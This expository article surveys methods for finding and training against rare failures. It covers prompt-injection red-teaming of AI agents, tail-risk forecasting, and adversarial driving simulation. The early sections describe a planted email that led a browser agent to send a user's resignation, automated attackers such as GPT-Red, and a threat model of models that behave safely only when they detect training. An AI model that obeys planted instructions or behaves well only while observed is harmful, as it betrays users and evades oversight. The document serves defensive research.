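Developers now run this loop on models in wide use, mostly using programs to search. A common target is prompt injection, in which a stranger plants instructions in a web page or email in the hope that an AI agent reading it will follow them instead of the user's. Automated search suits this kind of failure because a program can often check whether the agent did something forbidden, such as sending a file to an outside address. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), pairing automated search with adversarial training is common practice in both industry and research. Search programs trained by reinforcement learning tend to produce similar attacks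 repeatedly, and newer methods counter this by favouring attacks with different wording.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a failure in a browser agent. OpenAI's search program planted an email containing a prompt injection in a simulated inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained the agent on attacks like this one and released the retrained model to all Atlas users. It did not publish failure rates from before and after the retraining, and it wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

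Seven months later, OpenAI published much more in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model trained specifically to find such failures. Its training used about as much computing as the company uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. GPT-Red trains against a varied group of defending models that are learning at the same time. It scores when it causes a valid failure, and a defender scores when it resists and still completes the user's task, so a defender can't win by refusing everything. In early runs with only one defender, the attacking model often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several defenders with different weaknesses made it keep looking for other attacks.

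OpenAI then used what GPT-Red found to train GPT-5.6. Anthropic has trained Claude in a similar way, by rewarding it for recognising and refusing instructions planted in simulated web pages. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against earlier and later models from both companies.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| One class of attack that GPT-Red's predecessor found | GPT-5.1: 94.8% | GPT-5.6: 4.1% |
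| Browser tasks, model without other safeguards | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 13.8% | Claude Opus 4.5: 8.0% |
| Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |

The rows come from very different tests, so they can't show which company's models are safer. Anthropic reported that improved safeguards around Opus 4.5, including classifiers that scan incoming text, cut the 8.0 percent figure to 1.4 percent. The last row comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3 percent. In Anthropic's safety tests of agents, Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection.

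None of these comparisons isolates the effect of adversarial training, because successive models differ in many other ways. Wallace and colleagues provide better evidence from a smaller experiment, in which they trained the same kind of defender against different searchers. The defender improved fastest and ended up most robust when the searcher also kept learning.

The first row of the table mostly tests for recurrence, since GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from the same source. To test for transfer, Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out whole data sets and every task in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 percent and 89 percent of the attacks in these tests, compared with 95.9 percent in the first row, though these attacks were deliberately hard and some of the test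 labels are wrong. The model also resisted every attack people wrote for a public competition in 2025, except one that the grader had scored wrongly.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter account for the public, reports that the training did not affect ordinary abilities and that the company checked for over-refusal, but it gives no figures for either.

Attack success rates also depend heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and that the rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 98 percent of the time. So the failures seem to cluster, with attacks succeeding quickly in some situations and failing every time in others, a pattern that the average over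 first attempts doesn't show.

Searches have become much larger. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request, and it planned to continue searching during deployment.

### Failures that search cannot reach

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives three reasons why a model can still behave catastrophically after adversarial training. Users may try inputs that the developer never considered. Attackers may search harder for failures than the developer did. And a capable model may behave well on any input it classifies as likely to come from training, so the developer finds no failures to correct.

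The center, a research group that Christiano founded, proposes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an example of one. Its illustration is an output that counts as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 ways at once, each of which depends on an internal feature that is active on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{20} = 10^{-40}$$

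Nobody could measure the probability that all 20 features are active together by sampling, but a few thousand samples are enough to estimate how often each one is active. Combining those estimates this way assumes that the features are independent. If they always appeared together, the true probability would be 1 in 100.

One method the center suggests therefore tracks how the features vary together. It starts with a description of the possible inputs and approximates the activity in the network's first layer by a normal distribution with the right averages and correlations. It then uses this to calculate the distribution in the next layer, and continues layer by layer until the last, where it estimates the probability of a catastrophe. Training can then reduce that estimate directly.

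Even an inaccurate estimate could expose a model that was only pretending to be safe. Such a model would sometimes mistake training for deployment and cause harm on purpose. The center argues that this would make its probability of catastrophe far higher than that of a harmless model, which could cause one only by accident. The idea is attractive but still only a proposal. In the center's experiments, its methods had not beaten importance sampling, and it didn't yet know how to build the catastrophe detector they require.

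### Forecasting from the near misses in a test set

A more practical method uses the variation in a chatbot's answers. A chatbot picks each word at random according to calculated probabilities, so a test question that got a safe answer might have got a dangerous one on another try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the chance of a dangerous answer to each question, which they call the elicitation probability. If they are looking for one exact answer, they can calculate its probability from the model's word probabilities, even when it is one in a million. Otherwise, they have to ask the same question a hundred times or more.

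The questions with the highest elicitation probabilities are the near misses of the test. Nothing went wrong, but they show how close the model came. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and assume that, for the highest scores, the share of questions that score at least ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b$$

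Here 1/n is the share of questions that reach a given score, so a score that one question in a thousand reaches has n = 1,000. The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extends the line to the number of questions expected in real use. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate hundred-year floods, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions.

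Suppose a developer tests 1,000 questions. The worst question has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, and the tenth worst has one of 10⁻⁶. The real method uses all ten points, but this example uses only these two for simplicity. On the straight line, every tenfold increase in n multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 4/6, or two-thirds.

| Worst question in | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
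|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

If users ask 100,000 such questions once each, adding up the risks along the line gives about a 10 percent chance of at least one dangerous answer. The same sum for the 1,000 test questions gives a chance of less than 1 in 5,000. The developer would almost certainly see no dangerous answers in the test, even though its near misses already indicate a risk at a larger scale.

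Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72 percent across all the sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, while those from a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72 percent of the time. Their method also forecast fairly well which of many background instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking actions in multiple-choice questions.

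An error of up to a factor of ten is acceptable when the alternative is no forecast. But the forecast is based on ten data points, and Jones and colleagues checked it only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set. The forecast also assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers did, which isn't true of attackers who adapt to the model.

### Training a model to fail predictably

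*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows when these forecasts go wrong. For almost any practical choice of sizes, the method tends to predict too much risk, which is the safer mistake. The dangerous exception is when the test set happens to miss a rare mode, a distinct group of inputs with a high risk of failure. A group that makes up 0.15 percent of all inputs has an 86 percent chance of being absent from a test set of 100, and a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once among 2,000 inputs in real use. When the group is missing from the test set, the line extends only the scores of ordinary inputs, and the forecast is far too low.

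Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast fits. At each step, the program splits a pool of tasks at random into a small test set and a large imitation of real use. It forecasts the highest risks in the large set from the small one, and computes the forecastability loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j w_j\,(\hat{Q}_j - Y_j)^2$$

Yⱼ is the j-th highest risk in the large set, Q̂ⱼ is the forecast for it, and the weights wⱼ make each order of magnitude of deployment size count equally. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this loss, and a second term keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour or good at its main task.

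A model can also become predictable by getting worse. In an illustrative run without protection against this, training raised the forecast chance of failure on the worst prompt from 35 percent to about 98 percent, but it also raised the true chance from 93 percent to about 98 percent. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any update that would raise a task's risk, so the main way left to reduce the loss is to make the underestimated failures less likely.

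In the first experiment, a small language model, Qwen3 0.6B, had to keep secret a one-word password given in its instructions. Most prompts were moderately good attempts to extract the password, and a few were highly optimised. On passwords that were not in the training data, forecastability training cut the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt about 60-fold, while ordinary fine-tuning against leaks cut it less than 20-fold. Both methods made leaks practically impossible on the test prompts, but ordinary fine-tuning changed the model's response to everyday prompts over a hundred times as much as forecastability training did. This difference in side effects may matter more than the better forecast.

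In the second experiment, a policy had to reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15 percent were full of them. After forecastability training, the worst shortfall from the best possible score fell by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 after ordinary fine-tuning, and average performance also improved slightly more. Forecast error fell by a factor of 14 after forecastability training and 15 after ordinary fine-tuning. A simple correction to the forecasts afterwards raised these factors to 52 for forecastability training and 26 for ordinary fine-tuning.

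Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge that these tests are small and artificial, and the gain in accuracy was smaller when they repeated the password game with an 8-billion-parameter model. A more basic limit is that they designed the rare modes themselves and drew the training tasks from the same mixture, so the model could learn about traps and optimised prompts before the final test. Developers can't include a rare mode in the training tasks if they don't know it exists.

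### Starting the search from a real incident

An incident shows that a failure mode exists, which a forecast from a small test set is likely to miss, and it gives the search a place to start. OpenAI plans to use its Atlas loop this way, by feeding in techniques that real attackers have used and training the agent on the results.

Search also improves on just writing variants of an incident, because it tests each variant on the current model and keeps the ones that still cause a failure. For the chatbot that recommended an adult dose for a six-year-old, a search program could vary the medicine, the patient and the number of messages between the patient's details and the dosing question. It might find that the chatbot still takes a child's age into account after two messages but not after five, or that it handles children well once someone has corrected it but still fails to account for a patient's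 pregnancy. Engineers would then know where more training data would help.

But the program searches only where the engineers direct it, and counts only what they define as a failure. If they set it to find wrong doses, it will never report a recipe with nuts given to a user who mentioned a nut allergy. If an expert has to judge every dose, the search will be much smaller than GPT-Red's.

Even very strong searchers have this limitation. On a set of scenarios that people had prepared, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent and human attackers in 13 percent. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had found the opposite, with human experts consistently beating automated systems at inventing attacks. But the GPT-Red comparison measured only skill within given scenarios, and Wallace and colleagues note that people may still think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not consider.

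A real incident can also test the search. Before training on it, engineers can check whether earlier searches had found something similar. If they had, the training that followed was too weak or wore off. If they hadn't, the search missed a kind of failure, and the cases most similar to the incident are a good place to start exploring it. Over many incidents, the share that the search had found in advance would be a better measure of its coverage than a low success rate for attacks by the company's own searcher.

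## Driving simulation: training on recorded near misses and variations of them

Engineers can vary a chatbot incident by rewriting the prompt, but they have to rebuild a driving incident in a simulator before they can vary it. Their choices in rebuilding it heavily affect what the network can learn.

### From one recording to 360 scenes

In the twenty-second recording of the child behind the van, the car's software has already turned its sensor readings into a list of objects, with a position, size and speed for each. Engineers place these objects on a map of the street and run the scene forward. If the driving network works from camera images, the simulator also has to generate those images. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simulating the Unseen* that recent methods can build photorealistic copies of a place from recorded images, but these copies often lack the geometry needed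 to simulate collisions and friction.

The recording also has no data on the child before she stepped out, so the engineers have to invent where she was and how fast she was moving.

The people in the scene then have to react to the car. If the recording is simply played back, a car that slows from 40 to 30 kilometres an hour three seconds before the child steps out is about 8 metres farther back when she appears, and has 23 metres to stop in instead of 15. It passes the test easily, partly because it arrived late. One remedy is to have her step out when the car reaches a chosen distance from her. The other drivers also need models, so that someone following the test car brakes when it brakes.

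Now the engineers can vary the scene. Suppose they choose:

- five approach speeds, from 30 to 50 kilometres an hour
- seven distances at which the child comes into view, from 3 to 21 metres
- a dry road, where the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, or a wet one, where it manages 5
- a van, a bus or a hedge to hide her
- a car close behind, or none

That makes 420 scenes. The last step is to discard those that no driver could survive. A car that reacts after t seconds and brakes at a can stop within a distance d if its speed is at most

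$$v_{\max} = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}$$

With a reaction time of half a second and a dry road, this gives a speed of 41 kilometres an hour when the child appears 15 metres ahead, and 23 kilometres an hour when she appears 6 metres ahead.

The number of scenes in which the car can stop in time depends on when the scene starts. If it starts as the child appears, that number is only 138 of 420. Discarding the other 282 would remove the scenes that best show why the car should have slowed down earlier. If the scene starts 40 metres sooner, even a car doing 50 kilometres an hour can brake gently to 20 within about 32 metres, and from 20 it can stop within 6 metres on a wet road. Only the 60 scenes in which the child appears 3 metres ahead remain doubtful, because the car would have to pass at 13 or 14 kilometres an hour. Engineers who consider 15 the lowest reasonable speed for passing a parked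 van would discard those and keep 360.

Each scene also needs a counterpart in which nobody steps out. Otherwise the network may learn that every parked van hides a child.

The 360 scenes still leave out many situations. They all take place on one street, and the child never stops halfway and runs back. They also vary each condition separately. Li and colleagues criticise existing simulators for this, because dangerous combinations, such as poor grip with late braking and poor visibility, then turn up too rarely or in unrealistic proportions. In heavy rain the car might need a second to recognise the child. At 40 kilometres an hour on a wet road it would then take 23.5 metres to stop, more than the longest distance in the set.

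### Crashes that did not happen

A crash database would not contain the van episode. Li and colleagues argue that models of crash risk have to learn from crashes that could have happened, because there are too few real ones and the records contain too little information about the seconds before them. The United States had 1.26 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023.

In the rebuilt scene, suppose the child was equally likely to step out at any moment from half a second before she did to half a second after. At 40 kilometres an hour, the car hits her if she steps out more than 0.06 seconds later than in the recording, so the chance of a crash was 44 percent. At 35 it would have been 15 percent, and at 30 it would have been zero. Training on these chances could teach a network to slow down, which the recording's single harmless outcome would not. But the half-second is a guess,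 and widening it to a full second either way raises the chance at 30 kilometres an hour from zero to 15 percent.

It is also unclear which encounters should count as near misses. A common measure is time to collision, the time until impact if nobody changes speed or direction. In the van case it was 1.35 seconds. Li and colleagues write that there is no agreement on what values between about 1 and 2.5 seconds mean, and that countless encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. They would add near misses to the training data when a model puts the chance of a crash above some threshold, so the model's errors would affect which ones it learns from. They also suggest discarding generated scenes until the simulated crash rate matches real crash records. This is a sensible check, but a matching crash rate does not show that the individual scenes are realistic. Their article sets out a research programme,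 so evidence that such training works has to come from other sources.

### Looking for rare cases in real data

Waymo, the robotaxi company, has years of recordings, and two of its 2022 studies looked for the most useful parts of them. The first, *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, was about recognising objects. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues trained a detector on a fully labelled tenth of a public set of 1,150 short scenes. A second model estimated how unusual each object in the remaining scenes was. People labelled the most unusual 3 percent or so, and software labelled the rest.

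The study tested the detection of rare objects on vehicles longer than 7 metres. The detector's average precision on them, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms, rose by 30.97 percent, from 0.436 to 0.571. Its precision on ordinary vehicles hardly changed. Detection also improved for other objects that the second model rated as rare. However, the study measured only detection, and better detection does not guarantee that a car will avoid a collision.

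Picking the objects that the detector had got most wrong gave a precision of 0.341 on large vehicles, slightly worse than the 0.355 from picking at random. Jiang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing rare objects from hard ones. More examples help with an oddly shaped lorry, but not with an object that is far away or mostly hidden, because the sensors receive too little information. The child behind the van is hard in this sense, because the van blocks the camera's view and more training cannot change that.

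In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a driving policy using data from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, split into ten-second segments. They used a classifier to pick out the segments most likely to end in a collision or near miss when another planner drove them in simulation. They trained the classifier on 5,600 such cases and 80,000 harmless ones, all labelled by people, so this method of finding near misses required thousands of examples to begin with.

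The new policy combined imitation of human drivers with reinforcement learning. Its score fell when the car left the road or came within a metre of another vehicle:

$$R_{\text{collision}} = \min(d - 1,\ 0)$$

where d is the distance in metres. Applied to pedestrians, this would give the van episode, which ended 60 centimetres short of the child, a score of −0.4 instead of 0. In a separate comparison, a graded score of this kind led to fewer failures than one that counted only actual failures.

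Training only on the hardest 1 percent of segments is a strong form of upweighting. The table shows how often the policies collided or left the road in simulation, and how far the combined policy travelled compared with the human driver.

| Training segments | Plain imitation, hardest 1% | Plain imitation, all | Combined, hardest 1% | Combined, all | Combined, distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
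| All | 9.7% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 3.4% | 95% |
| Hardest 10% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |
| Hardest 1% | 7.7% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 75% |

Some upweighting helped both policies, but going from the hardest 10 percent to the hardest 1 percent made both worse. A network that only imitates needs many examples of ordinary driving, and the number of failures in ordinary segments almost doubled.

The often-quoted 38 percent reduction in failures comes from the hardest segments, where the combined policy failed 2.6 percent of the time and a stronger imitation method failed 4.2 percent of the time. Over all segments, the imitation method failed slightly less often (2.5 percent, compared with 2.8 percent for the combined policy) and covered 97 percent of the distance human drivers did, compared with 88 percent. Some of the combined policy's safety came from making less progress. Adding a small reward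 for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the policy much less safe.

The simulation replayed other road users' recorded movements regardless of what the car did, which distorted the results. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 of the combined policy's failures by cause. In 15 of them, a replayed road user ran into the car because it was no longer where the car in the recording had been.

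### Adding simulated hazards to real data

Recordings can only supply hazards that someone has encountered. In *RoboTron-Sim*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2025) created new ones using CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They added 47,553 simulated samples to 28,130 real ones from nuScenes, a public data set. The simulated data included 13 kinds of rare hazard, such as pedestrians stepping out unexpectedly, and much more night driving, rain and turning than the real data.

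Their driving network, built on a language model that also takes images, predicts the car's path over the next three seconds. Training on simulated hard cases reduced its average distance from the human driver's path in real recordings from 1.40 to 0.81 metres at night and from 1.32 to 0.64 metres on turns. When the simulated scenes had the same mix of conditions as the real ones, the errors fell only to 1.00 metres at night and 1.21 metres on turns, so choosing hard cases mattered. The hard cases also improved ordinary driving slightly, though on straight roads the ordinary mix did better.

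These gains look larger than they are because the network began with large errors. VAD, an older driving model, already had an error of 0.94 metres at night without simulated data, and adding the data lowered it only to 0.93. Simulated images also differ from real ones, so a network may learn things from them that do not apply to real images. Xiao and colleagues reduced this problem by giving their network the city, whether the scene was simulated, and the position of each camera on the car.

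The test also provides little evidence about hazards like the van. It measured gains at night, in rain and on turns rather than for each of the 13 hazards. It was open-loop, meaning that the researchers compared the network's predicted path with a recording, and its predictions did not affect what happened next.

A learned world model could reduce the work of building hazards by hand. It is a network trained on recordings to predict how a scene will continue after a given action. Engineers can start it from a real moment and have a driving policy practise in the futures it generates. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe several such systems in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, including WorldRFT, which trains a policy further with rewards that account for collisions. They also warn that the generated scenes can contain errors and differ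 from real driving. Rare events are still a problem, because a world model trained on a million parked vans and one child will be least reliable at predicting what happens after a child steps out.

### Unsafe paths beside the safe one

NegWAM, a system by Zhang and colleagues, uses a world model differently. It starts from a network that predicts both the upcoming video and the car's path. Like other networks trained by imitation, this one learns what a human driver did but not which nearby paths would have been dangerous. NegWAM supplies examples of those dangerous paths, much as Winston's teacher showed the program things that were almost arches.

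For each recorded scene, a program takes a library of 16,000 possible four-second paths and keeps those that stay, on average, within a metre of the human driver's path. A rule-based evaluator plays each one against the recorded traffic, and those that score zero become the unsafe examples. Further training then discourages the network from predicting anything close to them:

$$\ell = \max(0,\ 0.9\,a - d)$$

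Here a is the average distance between an unsafe path and the human path, and d is the average distance between the unsafe path and the network's predicted path. The human path never incurs a penalty. In a second exercise, the network learns to rank the human path above the unsafe ones for a given scene.

In the van case, braking a tenth of a second later would carry the car 1.1 metres farther, into the child. That path lies 0.8 metres on average from the recorded one, which is also the median distance in Zhang and colleagues' data. The program keeps only paths within one metre, so it would keep this one, and the method could teach the car to brake promptly. It would not teach the car to approach more slowly, because paths at 30 and 40 kilometres an hour are about 6 metres apart on average over four seconds.

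Further training that included unsafe paths raised the network's overall driving score from 37.7 to 40.4 out of 100 on a set of difficult scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real recordings. The same amount of further training without unsafe paths raised it to 38.2. On ordinary scenes, the training with unsafe paths raised the score from 92.2 to 93.3.

Training on the unsafe paths mostly helped the network stay on the road. Nearly all of the improvement in the overall score came from keeping to the drivable area. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell slightly, from 96.8 to 96.6 in the first stage of the difficult test and from 79.5 to 79.2 in the second.

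Transfer to HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, was also mixed. Zhang and colleagues ran the network there without further training. Its driving score rose from 64.0 to 81.7 in easy scenes, but fell from 16.1 to 14.2 in hard ones and from 12.6 to 10.8 in extreme ones. The overall average rose from 27.2 to 30.6 despite the declines in the hard and extreme scenes, which most resemble rare events.

### Handing over to an expert

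All of these methods choose their material before training. SAGE-RL, which Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, introduced, chooses it while driving. A set of world models predicts the next few moments, and the program calculates a signal that the researchers call fear:

$$F = \beta\,\hat{c} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\sigma}$$

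where ĉ is the predicted chance of a safety violation, σ̂ is the models' uncertainty and β sets the balance between them. When F passes a threshold, an expert takes over. The threshold is lower in situations that the world models have recently predicted badly. The policy then learns from what the expert did, with more weight on actions that seem much better than its own.

In one test, similar to the van case, a pedestrian in the CARLA simulator steps out from in front of a parked truck, a hazard new to the agent. D3QN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, collided at first and still had similar collisions after long training. SAGE-RL improved more steadily, kept a longer time to collision and became faster again after a cautious start.

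But the agent learned over repeated encounters with the same hazard, and its expert had learned from human demonstrations and corrections. After a real incident, a company may have no expert that handles the situation well. There is also always a hidden pedestrian in the test, so an agent could do well by slowing down for every parked truck.

The amount of practice is clearer in a different experiment. The agent drove one long simulated route for 1,000 episodes, then a new one with unfamiliar vehicles, such as fire engines, for 500. Its performance fell less after the change than that of two other learning programs, and it recovered faster. This was quick for reinforcement learning, but the agent had 500 drives in which to adapt, rather than one event.

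Hu and colleagues provide better evidence of transfer, using 500 scenes based on Waymo recordings. They trained on 400 of the scenes, along with riskier variants in which other cars cut in, and tested on the remaining 100. The table shows how often each policy collided in the test scenes.

| Policy | Ordinary scenes | Riskier variants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning (SAC) | 21.2% | 43.8% |
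| An earlier fear-based method | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| SAGE-RL | 8.8% | 13.2% |

In ordinary scenes, SAGE-RL drove only about 5 percent slower than the standard program, so it did not improve simply by driving slowly. The riskier test scenes were new, but they came from the same generator as the training scenes, so the results show transfer to new places more than to new kinds of hazard. A collision rate of nearly 9 percent in ordinary scenes would also be far too high on a real street.

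The researchers also tried the method on a small wheeled robot indoors, which reached its goal in all 80 trials. In one task, an obstacle kept cutting across the robot's path, and the expert responded by stopping abruptly. Over nine rounds of driving and further training, the robot learned to pass behind the obstacle instead, which shows that the policy can improve on its expert's response.

### Making single events matter less

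An alternative is to simulate so much driving that almost every kind of event happens often. In self-play, copies of one policy control all the cars in the simulation, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy learns. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy this way over 1.6 billion kilometres, without any human driving data. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, produces 42 years of driving per hour on a single eight-chip computer. The policy beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks, and the paper reports that it averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

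At one van scene per five million miles, 1.6 billion kilometres would contain about 200 of them, and the recording from the real street would be one more example. But the simulator has to produce such scenes, and in the usual form of self-play it cannot. *Pictura* (2026) notes that the simulated cars receive exact information about their surroundings that few if any real sensors could supply. If that information includes the child's position, she is not hidden, and the policy has no reason to slow down for a van.

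*Pictura* and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) replace this information with simple camera-like views, which a simulator can produce fast enough for self-play. In these views, a van can hide a child from the driving system. Engineers could then use one real near miss to decide what to put in the simulator, and the system could practice it repeatedly through self-play.

Training on a wider variety of places also reduces collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained by self-play on 10 maps caused collisions in 42.8 percent of tests, compared with 5.8 percent for 1,000 maps and 3.2 percent for 10,000. This is a reason for caution about the 360 van scenes, which all use one map. Human data can partly make up for a shortage of maps. With 100 maps, adding half an hour of human driving cut the collision rate from 28.9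 to 16.8 percent. Human data also addresses another weakness of self-play. A policy that has only encountered copies of itself may drive in ways that people do not expect, which *SPACeR* (2025) describes as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*) tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu, with far less computing power and models about a tenth of the size. In CARLA, the better of their models at avoiding collisions did so about as well as the GIGAFLOW policy, but its overall driving score on one set of routes was 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. It often ran stop signs because nothing in its training penalised doing so.

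The model had also learned to drive around red lights. The simulator represented each red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised the model for crossing it. In about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car had moved into the oncoming lane and driven past the end of the line. The model's 57 years of simulated practice could not correct this, because the simulator treated the manoeuvre as legal. An engineer can see that the line is too short by watching one recording.

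## Driving simulation: searching for dangerous scenarios

An adversarial search creates dangerous situations on purpose, whereas in self-play they occur only as often as the simulated traffic happens to produce them. One program, the attacker, controls a car or pedestrian near the tested car and scores points when the tested car fails. In the van scene, an attacker that controlled when the child steps out would soon find the extra quarter of a second that turns the near miss into a collision.

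When engineers use such searches to measure risk, they keep the car's policy fixed and estimate how often it would crash in ordinary traffic, so they need to know how likely each dangerous scene is. When they use the searches for training, the policy learns from the scenes the attacker finds, and most methods ignore how likely those scenes are. Ignoring likelihood is simpler, but it can produce a policy that is far too cautious for real traffic.

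### Measuring risk

Because of the curse of rarity that Liu and Feng described, plain simulation of ordinary traffic produces very few crashes. Importance sampling helps here because a simulator can supply new dangerous scenes. The attacker makes dangerous manoeuvres more common, and each crash then counts with the weight

$$W(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

where P(x) is the probability of that course of events in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability with the attacker at work. Suppose a human driver in a certain position would cut in front of the tested car once in 10,000 times, and the attacker raises this to once in 10. A crash after the cut-in then counts as a thousandth of a crash. With these weights, the estimated crash rate is correct on average.

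*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used importance sampling to test a complete driving system on a simulated highway. Importance sampling measured crash risk 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling.

Longer trips are harder because the weights of individual decisions multiply. If a trip contains 100 decisions and the attacker changes the probability of each by a factor of up to 1.25, the weight of the whole trip can range from about one five-billionth to five billion. A few crashes with huge weights then dominate the estimate, and the effective sample size falls sharply.

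In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, avoided this by letting the attacker act only at a few moments. Their method goes as follows:

1. Build a simulation of ordinary traffic from recordings of human drivers.
2. At every moment, estimate the chance that the tested car will crash within the next second or so, erring on the high side.
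3. Delete the moments at which this estimate shows no danger, and join the remaining ones together. The outcome of a trip then passes straight back from one critical moment to the one before it.
4. Train a neural network on these moments to choose which manoeuvre a nearby vehicle should make, and with what probability. At all other times, every vehicle drives as the recorded humans did.
5. Multiply each crash by its weight.

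Feng and colleagues prove that the deletion leaves the average gradient unchanged while greatly reducing its variance. They first tried it on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the tested car and received 20 points for every crash. The deletion removed 99.3 percent of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

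For measuring risk, the number of crashes is the wrong score, because the attacker could cause thousands of crashes of one kind and miss the kinds that matter most in real traffic. Feng and colleagues used this score instead:

$$r(x) = -\,\mathbb{I}_{\text{crash}}(x)\; W_{\pi}(x)\; W_{b}(x)$$

The first factor is 1 if the trip ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. W_π is the weight under the attacker that is learning, and W_b is the weight under the fixed attacker that collects the data. The learning attacker is penalized most for a crash when it still assigns that crash too little probability compared with ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues used a fixed attacker to collect the data because the method underestimated the crash rate when the learning attacker collected its own.

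In the basic experiment, each test was 400 metres of driving on a two-lane highway. The tested car crashed about once in 6.3 million tests in ordinary traffic and once in 312 with the attacker, so each crash with the attacker counted on average as one twenty-thousandth of an ordinary crash. Estimating the crash rate to within 30 percent took 190 million ordinary tests, which would contain about 30 crashes. With the attacker it took about 91,000 tests, roughly 2,100 times fewer. Those tests would contain nearly 300 crashes, but because the crashes are weighted unequally, they give only about as much precision as 30 equally weighted ones.

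The speed-up was similar at a simulated roundabout. Feng and colleagues also used the same attacker, without retraining it, to measure a second driving system about a thousand times faster than with plain sampling. They then put a real Lincoln on two test tracks and fed virtual traffic to its software, so that the car could brake for simulated vehicles. Across all their experiments, the speed-up was between 1,000-fold and 100,000-fold.

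Those estimates can be no more accurate than the simulation of ordinary traffic. If the recordings contain no children behind vans, P(x) is zero for every such scene, and reweighting cannot add the missing risk to the estimate.

### From measuring to training

Much of the later work on training builds on CAT (closed-loop adversarial training), which dates from 2023. It starts from a recorded traffic scene, in which a network trained on real traffic proposes several paths that one other vehicle might have taken. CAT picks the path with the highest value of

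$$P(\text{path}\mid\text{scene}) \times P(\text{car's response}\mid\text{path}) \times P(\text{collision}\mid\text{path, response})$$

The first factor favours plausible paths, and the other two favour paths that lead the current policy into a collision. The policy then trains on the altered scene. Since the second factor depends on how the policy currently drives, the attacks change as the policy learns.

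CAT searches only for collisions. The Michigan group that developed dense reinforcement learning has since applied the idea of critical moments to training, and found near misses useful too. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that training on crashes and near misses together improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90 percent at Mcity, the university's test track. In simulated tests, near misses were about a thousand times as common as crashes, and each one is an example of escaping a dangerous situation. This fits Liu and Feng's earlier argument for including near misses. But the announcement doesn't give crash counts or explain what the 90 percent measures.

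### Scenes that nobody could survive

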